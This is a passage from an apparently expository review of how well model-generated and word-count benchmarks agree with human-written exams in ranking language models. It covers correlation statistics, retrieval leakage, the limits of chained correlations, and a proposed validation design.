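A test with 335 questions has a random error of about 2.7 points for a model that gets 60% right. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation between two such tests is 225 / (225 + 7.3) ≈ 0.97. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, the expected correlation falls to 9 / (9 + 7.3) ≈ 0.55, even though the tests are equally good.

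Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found the same effect in published results for dozens of benchmarks and more than 200 models. The benchmarks agreed less about models that were neighbours in a ranking than about the same number of models picked at random, and the difference was largest in small groups. They almost never agreed on the top three models. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for groups of different sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

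If a laboratory is choosing among three good models, a correlation with human-written tests over a wide range of model sizes will make the benchmark look more useful than it is. That range includes pairs such as TinyLlama and Llama-3-8B, which a laboratory rarely needs a benchmark to tell apart.

The Argonne data only partly follow the rule, however. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 among the five best models, higher than for all eight. Most of the disagreement comes from OLMo, which did better on the exam than the other models' results would suggest. Five models are very few, but this is a reason to look at the individual scores rather than assume that agreement gets worse near the top.

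### Agreement on order but not on scores

The eight models average 14.7 points more on the generated test than on the exam, but the gap varies by model. It is 26 points for Gemma and 9 for TinyLlama, while OLMo did better on the exam. A laboratory therefore can't convert a generated-test score into an exam score by subtracting 15.

Fitting a straight line works better, but not well:

exam score = 4.9 + 0.68 × generated score.

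For a new model that gets 80% on the generated test, the line predicts about 59.5% on the exam. Because the line is fitted to only eight models, the 95% prediction interval runs from roughly 38% to 81%, which is too wide to be useful.

More than half of the average gap comes from mathematics. On the 189 questions that need no mathematics, the models average 55.0%, only 6.7 points below the generated test. The Pearson correlation also rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.94. A laboratory could make a similar split before deciding that a whole benchmark is too easy, because adding the missing kind of question may be enough to fix it.

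The five best models are within 9.3 points of each other on the generated test but spread over 18.1 points on the exam. The generated test can still distinguish them more reliably because it is larger. Its standard error is 0.3 points at scores around 80%, against about 2.6 points for the exam at its typical scores.

Other comparisons have also found that generated questions are easier. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compares human-written reading tests with versions that models generated to the same specifications. People often rated the generated items as more valid, but they were easier for models. Majurski and Matuszek found that their longest generated questions tended to be easy, but length can't be the only reason, because the human-written questions in CondaQA, one of the reading tests, were considerably longer than the generated ones.

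Generated tests aren't always easier, though. *YourBench*'s versions of MMLU subjects were harder on average than the originals, and BenchMaker is designed to make its questions harder. Even if a generated test has ranked models well, its score level needs a separate check.

### When the models can look things up

Many laboratories will connect a small model to a search program, an arrangement called *retrieval*, and will want to know how much it helps and for which model. The two Argonne tests give different results.

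On the generated test, retrieving passages from the papers raised the scores of all eight models, by 13.0 points on average. On the exam, the average gain was 6.7 points. OLMo gained six points on the generated test but fell from 44.6% to 26.9% on the exam, so a laboratory with only the generated test would have concluded that retrieval helps OLMo.

The order of the models also changed. With passages, SmolLM3 came first on the exam, up from seventh, but remained sixth on the generated test. The Spearman correlation between the tests dropped from 0.95 to 0.62. The Pearson correlation was still 0.93, mainly because OLMo and TinyLlama were far behind on both.

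One likely reason for the larger gains is that Gokdemir and colleagues built the search index from the same pieces of text they had given GPT-4.1. The index therefore held the passage behind the answer to every generated question. The exam questions came from elsewhere, so the index may not have held the answers to them.

The paper doesn't explain why passages lowered OLMo's score. OLMo can read only 2,048 tokens at once, so long passages may have left no room for part of the question. TinyLlama has the same limit, and both models ended up at about 26% on the exam, close to the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. This was an improvement for TinyLlama, which had started at 8.9%.

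The problem is worse for the paper's main proposal, which is to retrieve explanations instead of passages. GPT-4.1 answered all the generated questions, and the researchers stored its reasoning without the final answer. A model taking the generated test could retrieve GPT-4.1's explanation of the same question. That explanation may rule out the wrong options one by one, which reveals the answer without stating it. TinyLlama's score rose from 17.6% to 71.0% on the generated test, but only from 8.9% to 31.9% on the exam.

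Gokdemir and colleagues conclude that the explanations consistently beat both other settings on both tests, but their exam results include two exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.4% with passages and 68.6% with explanations. Llama-3-8B gained up to 6.7 points from explanations on the generated test but fell from 66.5% to 54.2% on the exam. On the exam questions that need no mathematics, it improved from 75.7% to 80.4%, so the explanations seem to have interfered mainly with calculations.

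A laboratory can make the generated test fairer by excluding each question's source paper, and any explanation written for that question, from the search. The model then has to find the fact in another paper, if one mentions it. Leaving the source in the index makes sense only if the collection will also contain the answers to users' questions.

### Larger comparisons

Majurski and Matuszek's main comparison used 100 passages from each of 12 datasets. Models' scores on the pooled multiple-choice questions from five generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 and a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with their scores on the human-written questions. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the Spearman correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.98.

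The two correlations measure different things. For the Spearman correlation, the researchers averaged each model's scores over the 12 datasets, giving 13 pairs of scores. The Pearson correlation uses a separate pair for each model on each dataset, 156 in all. Some of the difference between 0.91 and 0.74 therefore comes from averaging rather than from the choice between ranks and scores. The 156 pairs also can't be treated as independent observations in Fisher's formula, because each model appears 12 times.

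Most of the human-written questions in this comparison came from reading tests that were not meant to measure general knowledge. Majurski and Matuszek therefore also compared their textbook questions with the same six subjects of MMLU-Pro, without trying to match its topics. The correlations were 0.83 for the models' order and 0.78 for their scores. The interval for the order correlation runs from about 0.44 to 0.96, so the true value could easily be as high as in the main comparison, or much lower. This design is closer to what a laboratory would do, since its generated questions will seldom come from the same texts as the nearest human-written exam.

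Yuan and colleagues report higher figures for BenchMaker. In the first version of their paper, they tested 12 models and used GPT-4o mini as the generator. These are the Pearson correlations with three human-written tests:

| Human-written test | Plain prompt | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| HellaSwag | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Yuan and colleagues increased the number of models to 21 in the published version and report a correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro. The interval is 0.92 to 0.99, the narrowest in any of these studies. The correlation may be high partly because they generated 500 questions for each of 13 MMLU-Pro subjects, so the scores had little random error.

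They also used these three human-written tests to find the weaknesses of plain prompting, then designed BenchMaker to fix those weaknesses. Agreement will probably be somewhat lower when a laboratory uses BenchMaker in a field with no human-written test to learn from.

The results for mathematics are the best evidence of which improvements matter. Adding variety raised the correlation with MATH from 0.69 to 0.78, and checking the answers raised it to 0.84. Making the questions harder raised it to 0.94, even though the answer key became less accurate. The last increase makes sense if many of the earlier questions were too easy to separate the better models. In the experiments on self-bias, pooling several generators also raised agreement.

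Yuan and colleagues also reworded their prompt and generated each test again. With the plain prompt, the two versions of the mathematics test had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, but the correlation with MATH was only 0.69. Getting the same ranking from two generated versions of a benchmark is therefore no evidence that the ranking is right, because the same generator will probably make the same kinds of questions, with the same weaknesses, both times.

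### A study in which the order changed

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found much less agreement. They studied systems that search a company's documents and then have a language model write an answer. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions from each of four document collections. Two of the collections belonged to public question sets, and two came from Pegasystems, a software company, where people had put real questions to an internal chatbot and an expert had corrected the answers. Each human-written test had between 94 and 100 questions.

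One experiment used GPT-4o mini for every answer and changed only the search settings. The system could retrieve one passage, five, ten, or ten with no minimum relevance. These four versions mostly ranked similarly on human-written and generated questions. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by the short word sequences they shared with the reference answer. With two other measures of similarity it was 0.67, which corresponds to agreement on the order of five of the six pairs of versions.

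The other experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. This time, the rankings from the generated questions differed greatly from those from the human-written tests. Some correlations were near zero, and some were negative, which means that the generated questions tended to reverse the order from the human-written tests.

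van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes. Real users asked general or vague questions, while GPT-4o asked narrow, technical ones, and models differ in how they handle vagueness. GPT-4o was also one of the tested models, so the reference answers may have favoured its style. Chance probably contributed too, because 100 questions can't reliably separate models of similar ability.

This appears to be the opposite of the Argonne result, where the tests agreed about the models but not about retrieval, but the two studies made quite different comparisons. The models that Gokdemir and colleagues tested at Argonne ranged from nearly useless to good, and a program only had to check which option they had chosen. Four of the five models that van Elburg and colleagues tested were commercial systems, and their scores depended on how they worded long answers. To test retrieval, Gokdemir and colleagues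 compared giving the models passages with giving them none. Van Elburg and colleagues varied the number of passages, and more was usually better on both tests.

The second experiment is weak evidence against multiple-choice tests of memory, since its models were given the documents and wrote free-form answers. It is more relevant as a warning to a laboratory that uses open questions, especially if its users write vaguely. Such a laboratory could collect some of its users' real questions, grade the models' answers by hand, and check whether the generated questions rank the models in the same order.

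### What averaging hides

*YourBench* reports the highest agreement, a Spearman correlation of 1.00 between models' scores on its generated questions and on the original MMLU. This correlation uses the average scores of eight Llama and Qwen models across seven subjects. When the scores for each subject are kept separate, giving 56 pairs, the correlation is only 0.30.

Within a subject, the generated and human-written tests rank models similarly, so the low figure is mostly not evidence that the generated test fails within subjects. Spearman correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 for astronomy, 0.88 for social science, 0.92 for virology and 0.93 for world religions.

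MMLU and the generated questions differ in which subjects are harder. The largest Llama 3 model scored 92% in social science and 56% in virology on MMLU, but 51% and 62% on the generated questions. Other models show the same reversal, so when all 56 pairs of scores go into one calculation, the difference in subject difficulty outweighs the similarity in how the models compare.

Averaging over subjects removes this disagreement, because every model was tested on the same seven subjects. The average is fine for choosing one model for general use. But a laboratory that used the generated scores to find a model's weak subjects would have trained the Llama model further in social science, whereas with MMLU scores it would have chosen virology.

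When a model-written benchmark and MMLU give different results, the errors could also be in MMLU. Gema and colleagues found faults in more than half of the virology questions they checked. A human-written test is a useful standard only if somebody has checked its answer key too.

The perfect correlation is also partly luck. When the averages on the generated questions are calculated from the subject scores, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B are 0.4 points apart, and Qwen2.5 7B and the first Qwen 72B model are 0.2 points apart. Each average has a standard error of about one point. If both pairs had swapped places, the Spearman correlation would have been 0.95. The paper's printed averages put the two Qwen models in opposite orders on the two tests, but several of those averages don't match the subject scores.

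### Which standard to use, and how high is high

The result also depends on which human-written test is used. Perlitz and colleagues report that AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well chat models follow instructions, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. Its correlation with MT-Bench, which is supposed to measure much the same thing, was 0.57. The choice of models also mattered, with the correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranging from about 0.65 to 0.99.

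They recommend averaging several suitable tests into one standard and choosing at least ten models at random. Following all their advice reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

They also advise against fixed thresholds for good agreement. Qian and colleagues, for instance, call an average Kendall correlation above 0.7 high. Other researchers apply thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8 to different kinds of correlation, although Pearson correlations tend to be higher than Kendall correlations for the same data. In the results that Perlitz and colleagues analysed, the relationship was roughly

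Pearson = 0.86 × Kendall + 0.21,

so a Kendall correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81.

Perlitz and colleagues compare a new test with existing ones, and accept it if its correlation with a reference test is less than one standard deviation below the existing tests' average. Suppose that several established biology tests have Kendall correlations with a professional exam that average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A generated test with a correlation of 0.68 would pass, because it is 0.7 standard deviations below the average. The rule is sensible because even good human-written tests don't agree perfectly, but in a field where the existing tests are poor, a poor new test can pass. A narrow field may also have too few tests to calculate an average.

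### Agreement with tests on other subjects

A generated benchmark may agree closely with a human-written exam in the same field mostly because both reflect the models' general ability. If so, a test on a different subject would agree with the exam just as well.

Majurski and Matuszek tested models on two academic papers, one about prosthetic hands and the other about leaked test questions. The models' rankings on the two papers had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open ones. The multiple-choice correlation is as high as the one between generated and human-written questions about the same passages. The tests clearly measured something consistently, but it can't have been knowledge of prosthetic hands, because the models ranked in nearly the same order on the unrelated paper.

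Desai and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which measured capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Rankings on two tests of the same capability often agreed no better than rankings on tests of different capabilities. Tests with a similar design sometimes agreed more than tests of the same capability. The models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Such a wide range raises every correlation, which would make smaller differences between capabilities hard to see.

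A laboratory can check for this by giving its models a third test on an unrelated subject, such as contract law. *Partial correlation* then estimates how far the generated test g and the exam e agree beyond what the third test t would predict:

r = (r_ge − r_gt × r_et) / √((1 − r_gt²)(1 − r_et²)).

If the generated test and the exam correlate at 0.91 with each other, and each correlates at 0.90 with the law test, their partial correlation controlling for the law test is (0.91 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ 0.53. Most of the agreement then reflects general ability, but the two biology tests also measure something in common that the law test does not.

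This calculation needs many more models than a ranking does. With eight models, the 95% interval around 0.53 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes zero, or no special agreement. With 50, it runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. A laboratory that can't test 50 models could instead compare two of similar size, one of which has had extra training on radiation biology papers. If the benchmark measures knowledge of the field, the specialised model should outscore the other by more on the generated test and the exam than on contract law.

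## Using a generated benchmark to validate another metric

A team with a new low-compute metric for a narrow field may have no human-written test to compare it with, and so may be tempted to use a generated benchmark instead. Sharma and colleagues validated their prediction-rank metric this way, using items written by Claude Sonnet 4.

### A test made by counting words

Sharma and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could build from a collection of papers without paying experts or a large model. They started with the full texts of 1.56 million papers from the preprint site arXiv and chose four fields: artificial intelligence (AI), physics and society, populations and evolution in biology, and general economics. They developed their program on the AI papers, then applied it unchanged to the other three fields. It works in four steps:

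1. It collects phrases of two to seven words that often occur together in the abstracts, drops general academic words such as "paper" and "framework", and merges phrases with nearly the same meaning. About 300 keywords remain in each field, such as "reinforcement learning".
2. It searches the full papers for sentences close in meaning to each keyword.
3. It counts the words in each keyword's sentences and keeps frequent ones as targets, except for words that occur with more than 80% of the keywords, such as "learning" in AI.
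4. It cuts sentences off just before a target word. The beginning becomes the prompt and the target word the answer.

With up to 50 items per keyword, each field has about 15,000 items. One prompt about reinforcement learning ends "involved the use of an Experience", and its target is "Replay", because experience replay is a standard technique in that field. No language model writes any of the text, although a small embedding model compares meanings in the first two steps.

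A second version of the test favours more specialised targets. It weights words by *TF-IDF*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its simplest form,

weight = count in the keyword's sentences × ln(all keywords / keywords that the word occurs with).

A word that occurs 100 times in the sentences about reinforcement learning, but with half of all the keywords, has a TF-IDF weight of 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69. A word that occurs only 40 times, but with a tenth of the keywords, gets 40 × ln 10 ≈ 92. For reinforcement learning, plain counts produce targets such as "policy" and "rewards", while TF-IDF produces "bandit" and "Bellman".

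Many of the items are rough. One prompt is "A branching random-walk model of disease outbreaks and the", with the target "percolation", which even an expert would be unlikely to guess. Such items mostly add noise, and averaging over thousands of them removes much of it, so the test can rank models well even if many of its items would be useless in an exam.

### The argument for the metric

Sharma and colleagues ruled out MMLU as a standard because the order of its answer options changed the ranking of the models. They gave Claude the top 20 keywords their program had found in a field and asked for 50 prompts on each, 1,000 easy to medium items in total. To check Claude's work, they took 281 items from *Understanding Deep Learning*, a textbook by Simon Prince. This expert set covers only AI, because writing one for every field would have taken too much time and expertise.

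Six base models completed all three kinds of items in the AI domain, and the researchers scored each model by its trimmed average prediction rank. The Pearson correlation with the expert set was 0.91 for Claude's benchmark and 0.99 for the word-count test.

In the other three fields there was no expert set, so the argument runs through Claude:

- Claude's benchmark agrees with experts in AI.
- The new metric agrees with Claude's benchmark in all four fields.
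- Therefore the new metric measures expert-level knowledge in all four fields.

The most detailed evidence for the metric's agreement with Claude comes from models that the researchers trained themselves. They further trained four copies of Llama-2 7B, each on texts about AI, computational linguistics, materials science, or culture and the humanities. They trained two more copies on AI texts combined with texts about either materials science or culture and the humanities. They then ran the AI tests on all seven versions, including the original model.

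Copies trained on AI or linguistics generally ranked the targets better than copies trained on unrelated subjects. Across these copies, Claude's benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with the word-count test and 0.89 with the TF-IDF test. Perplexity agreed less well with the benchmark, and a fourth measure, attribution rate, did not agree with it at all. The same experiment with GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, gave similar results.

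Sharma and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-2 on 12 fields in succession, from the least to the most similar to AI. Its scores on the new tests roughly tracked its scores on Claude's benchmark, while its perplexity and attribution rate showed no clear relationship with the benchmark scores. This adds less evidence than 13 separate models would, because each stage of training starts from the one before.

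*Attribution rate* is the share of a model's predicted words that are related to a subject. If a model reads "machine learning" and 35 of its 50 most likely next tokens are on a list of related words, the rate is 70%. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to study how knowledge develops through a model's *layers*, its successive stages of processing. Sharma's team used only the last layer, which is probably a poor place to look for knowledge because it has to predict the next word, and after "machine learning" that word is often "is".

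In an earlier version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues reported this pattern in GPT-2 XL. The probability of related words dropped in the final layers, and further training changed the attribution rate most in the middle layers. The metric's poor result may therefore come from the choice of layer.

### How certain the agreement with experts is

Six models are very few for estimating a correlation. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.99 for the correlation between Claude's benchmark and the expert set. If the true value were near 0.38, Claude's benchmark would be a poor substitute for expert items. The study's models also range from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and differences in size tend to raise the correlation between any two tests.

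The correlation of 0.99 between the new metric and the expert set is much more certain, with an interval from 0.91 to almost 1 even with only six models. The metric appears to agree with the experts better than Claude's benchmark does, although the benchmark is supposed to be the standard. This difference could be chance with so few models. But if it is real, someone using Claude's benchmark to compare metrics could choose a worse one over a better one. A metric that agreed perfectly with the expert set would have a correlation of only 0.91 with Claude's benchmark, while a metric that shared some of Claude's mistakes could reach 0.97.

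The choice of AI as the field also makes the check easier to pass, because the researchers developed their program on AI and it should work best there. They say they chose AI because they know it well enough to judge the items. It is an assumption that Claude writes equally good items about population biology or economics.

### Why two high correlations don't guarantee a third

Even if both correlations were known exactly, the conclusion would not necessarily follow. Good Morning America gives an example from baseball. Among New York Yankees with more than 300 at-bats in a season, those who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to hit more home runs. But triples and home runs were negatively correlated, probably because speed helps with triples and strength with home runs.

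A metric could agree with Claude's benchmark because both reward familiarity with scientific prose, while the benchmark agrees with experts because both reward knowledge of the field.

If a is the correlation between the expert set and Claude's benchmark, and b is the correlation between Claude's benchmark and the metric, then the correlation between the metric and the expert set must lie between

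ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains the geometry behind this by treating a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two directions. A correlation of 0.91 is an angle of about 24.5°, and one of 0.89 is about 27.1°. If the two angles open in opposite directions, the outer directions are 51.6° apart, a correlation of 0.62. If they open in the same direction, the outer directions are only 2.6° apart, and the correlation is almost 1.

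The formula gives the same result for the TF-IDF test:

0.91 × 0.89 ± √((1 − 0.91²)(1 − 0.89²)) ≈ 0.81 ± 0.19.

If the published correlations were exact and came from the same models, the metric's correlation with the expert set would be at least 0.62. It would be 0.81, the middle of the possible range, if the metric and the expert set shared nothing beyond what each shares with Claude's benchmark.

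The guarantee no longer holds once the uncertainty is included. With seven models, the interval for 0.89 runs from about 0.42 to 0.98. If the true correlations were 0.38 and 0.42, at the low ends of the two intervals, the correlation between the metric and the expert set could be anywhere from −0.68 to almost 1. *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1, and here they add up to about 0.32.

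The bound also requires all three correlations to come from the same models, but the 0.91 comes from six different base models and the 0.89 from seven versions of Llama-2 7B. Using unrounded correlations wouldn't fix this. Two tests that give similar results for the effects of further training may still rank Llama and Qwen differently.

Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out how high two of the correlations among three variables must be to guarantee a chosen minimum for the third, including when the variables come from different studies. If both equal r, the third is at least 2r² − 1. So both must be about 0.95 to guarantee a third correlation of 0.8, and more than 0.71 to guarantee a positive one.

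*When is correlation transitive?* shows that if two correlations are positive, the third also tends to be positive on average, even when the bound allows a negative value. The metric's agreement with Claude is therefore some evidence for the metric in economics, but weaker evidence than a high correlation suggests. Suppose the metric has a correlation of 0.95 with Claude's economics benchmark, and that benchmark has a correlation of only 0.6 with expert items. The metric's correlation with the expert items could then be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.82.

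### What the tests have in common

Claude's benchmark covers the same subject as the metric under test, and Claude wrote its items from keywords that the metric's own program had selected. Both tests also use unfinished sentences and score them by prediction rank with the same trimmed average.

Because the two tests share keywords, they can miss the same topics. If the program found no keywords about robotics, neither test would have items that target it. The tests would still agree about the models, so their agreement would not reveal that part of the field was missing.

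The shared format can raise the correlation directly. Suppose that differences between models on each test come from three sources: knowledge of the field, skill at that kind of test, and chance. Let knowledge and test skill each contribute a variance of 1, and chance a variance of 0.2. If two tests require the same skill, their correlation is

(1 + 1) / 2.2 ≈ 0.91.

If a third measure reflects knowledge equally well but requires an unrelated skill, its correlation with either test is only 1 / 2.2 ≈ 0.45, even though all three have the same correlation with knowledge itself, 1 / √2.2 ≈ 0.67. A researcher who used one of the first two tests as the standard would wrongly conclude that the other measures knowledge better than the third.

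Perplexity could be at this disadvantage in Sharma and colleagues' comparison. It averages over all tokens, not just targets, and they measured it on M2D2, a separate collection of texts sorted by field. Either difference could explain why it agreed less with Claude's benchmark. But using M2D2 should also have made the effects of training on AI papers easier to detect with perplexity, because the texts for further training came from the same collection.

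The results for perplexity also vary. It correlated well with Claude's economics benchmark across eight base models and failed only with chat models. In the earlier version of the paper, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the reference benchmark, perplexity correlated significantly with the reference even in an experiment on further training. On this evidence, a laboratory that only wants to compare base models has little reason to reject perplexity.

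A fairer test would calculate perplexity on the same sentences that the program cuts up, first over all the tokens and then over the targets alone. Sharma and colleagues did something close to the second calculation when they recorded the probability of each target. In the experiment with 12 fields, these probabilities followed much the same pattern as the ranks. The advantage over ordinary perplexity may therefore come mainly from looking only at technical terms rather than from using ranks. This supports the researchers' main objection to perplexity, that it mixes technical terms with ordinary words.

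A common problem is that two tests can agree because they share a method. When Desai and colleagues scored BBQ, a test of social bias, by accuracy, its ranking of models agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A metric that agreed closely with BBQ might therefore be measuring reasoning. They also point out that few benchmarks, if any, have passed a proper check of construct validity, so a new test usually has to be compared with one that may be invalid.

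### Evidence that doesn't depend on Claude

The direct correlation of 0.99 with the expert set is the best answer to these objections because it doesn't involve Claude, so neither the limits on chained correlations nor the shared keywords affect it. It is good evidence that sentences cut from research papers can rank base models in AI about as well as carefully chosen sentences from a textbook.

But the expert set also uses sentence completion and prediction rank, so the correlation can't show that the metric would agree with a different kind of expert test, such as an exam with open questions. The researchers also didn't report how well perplexity agreed with the expert set, although this comparison would have avoided using Claude.

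The experiments on further training provide another reply. A model trained on AI papers should learn more about AI than one trained on materials science, regardless of Claude's judgment. The metric showed this difference in two quite different models, Llama-2 7B and GPT-2 XL. The researchers also trained GPT-2 XL on one field and then another. Versions trained on AI last did best, and those trained on materials science last did worst. Among the versions that ended with materials science, the one trained on AI first still did better than the one that was not.

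Part of the improvement could come from familiar wording. The training texts and the test sentences both come from scientific papers on AI, and the two collections may share some papers, so a model could do better by remembering sentences. But remembering sentences can't explain the whole improvement, because the models trained on AI papers also did better on Claude's benchmark, for which Claude wrote new sentences.

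These experiments also don't separate the new metric from its rivals as clearly as the correlations suggest. During GPT-2 XL's training, perplexity and attribution rate also favoured the versions whose training ended with AI. Sharma and colleagues object mainly to two odd results for perplexity, one of them for a model trained on computational linguistics.

They also looked at which targets improved most when GPT-2 XL trained on AI papers. The quarter that improved most were closer in meaning to the phrase "Computer Science Artificial Intelligence" than the quarter that improved least. The difference was statistically significant but small. A random target from the most improved quarter would be closer to the phrase than a random target from the least improved quarter about 59% of the time. The 100 most improved targets include "reinforcement" and "critic", but also "paper", "Table" and "best".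 The 100 least improved include the AI terms "autoencoders" and "hyperparameters".

### Other metrics validated with the help of a model

*A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar approach for a test of 50 open questions. The test scores answers without a judge, but the researchers validated it partly by comparing its scores with those from a model acting as judge. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain style, a metric that does the same will look accurate. The researchers also compared their test with established benchmarks, which gives some protection against this problem.

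*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) proposes a method for testing metrics that score text quality. A model takes good reference texts and damages their meaning by several specified amounts. Each metric then scores the damaged texts, and the researchers calculate how closely its scores follow the amount of damage. The method avoids the problem of shared keywords because the metric being tested contributes nothing to the texts. However, it relies on the model to follow instructions about how much damage to do. If "severe" damage to a medical text leaves the dose unchanged while "mild" damage alters it, a metric that correctly treats the wrong dose as more serious will do worse on the test.

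*League of LLMs* (2025) has models evaluate each other and compares the resulting rankings with several outside tests. The Spearman correlations were 0.71 to 0.74 with three mathematics rankings, and 0.81 and 0.93 with two programming tests. These are all lower than the word-count test's correlation of 0.97 with Claude's benchmark, but they may be better evidence because the outside tests were not built from the new method's own material.

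Research on search engines shows how large the effect of shared methods can be. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reordered the results of search systems from a 2024 competition using Umbrela, a tool in which a language model rates how relevant a document is to a query. People judged the new order to be better. But when Umbrela also graded the reordered results, its grades ranked 18% of pairs of systems differently from human grades, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's ratings but 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones.

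Claude's benchmark is a milder case, since the program supplied only keywords, not answers. The danger would grow if developers adjusted their program until it agreed better with Claude, because they would then be fitting the metric to the benchmark meant to validate it.

Dietz and colleagues also warn that averages can hide disagreement. They cite a study in which two sets of ratings ranked conversational systems identically, although the correlation between individual ratings was as low as 0.12. Sharma and colleagues could check for this by comparing scores on each of the 20 keywords that their test shares with Claude's. Without this check, a laboratory might trust the metric to show which topics a model doesn't know, even though the evidence covers only whole fields.

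Another risk is that a standard validated on old models may not work on new ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that language models' relevance ratings agree less with human ratings for the best search systems. The prediction-rank study used models such as Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, none larger than 8 billion parameters. A laboratory choosing among the small models of 2026 would need to repeat at least part of the comparison.

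### A sounder validation

Suppose the radiation biology laboratory wants to use the word-count test to follow a small model through training. It could validate the test as follows:

1. Take the topics for the reference benchmark from a textbook's index or an exam syllabus, not from the program under test.
2. Have two unrelated generators write separate reference benchmarks.
3. Have experts write or select items in every field for which the laboratory wants to use the metric, including some in another format.
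4. Test at least 15 models of similar size from several developers.
5. Calculate perplexity on the same sentences that the new metric uses.
6. Decide in advance which results would count against the metric.

Using two generators makes it less likely that one model's biases determine the result. *TRUE* (2025), a method for rating search results, applies the same idea by using an OpenAI model to write the reasoning and Llama models for the evaluation. Two generators can still make the same mistakes, so they don't replace the expert items.

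Expert items are also a better use of money than a longer chain of correlations. Even if the correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 were each based on 15 models, their confidence intervals would extend down to about 0.75 and 0.69. At those values, the minimum possible correlation between the metric and experts would be only about 0.04. A hundred expert items in radiation biology would let the laboratory measure that correlation directly.

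The items in another format can show how much of the agreement comes from the test method. Desai and colleagues draw on a 1959 framework by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske for measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the results. The laboratory could test radiation biology and contract law, each with completions and open questions. The two biology tests should agree with each other more than the two completion tests do. If the biology completions correlate at 0.95 with the law completions but only 0.70 with the open biology questions, the format affects the scores more than the field does.

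A worthless metric can easily look good when it is tested on only a few models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used 15 models and gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation when the two tests are unrelated. With six models, the standard error is about 0.45, so two unrelated tests would have a correlation above 0.45 or below −0.45 about a third of the time. If the laboratory adjusts the metric while validating it, it should set aside a few models for a final check, as *EvalBuilder* does.

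As a last step, the laboratory could train one copy of a model on radiation biology papers and another on the same amount of text about contract law. Each copy should do better than the other on its own subject. Sharma and colleagues trained models on several subjects but tested all of them on AI, so they could not make this comparison. If the copy trained on biology papers also does better on contract law, the metric is probably measuring something more general than knowledge of a field, such as familiarity with academic writing.
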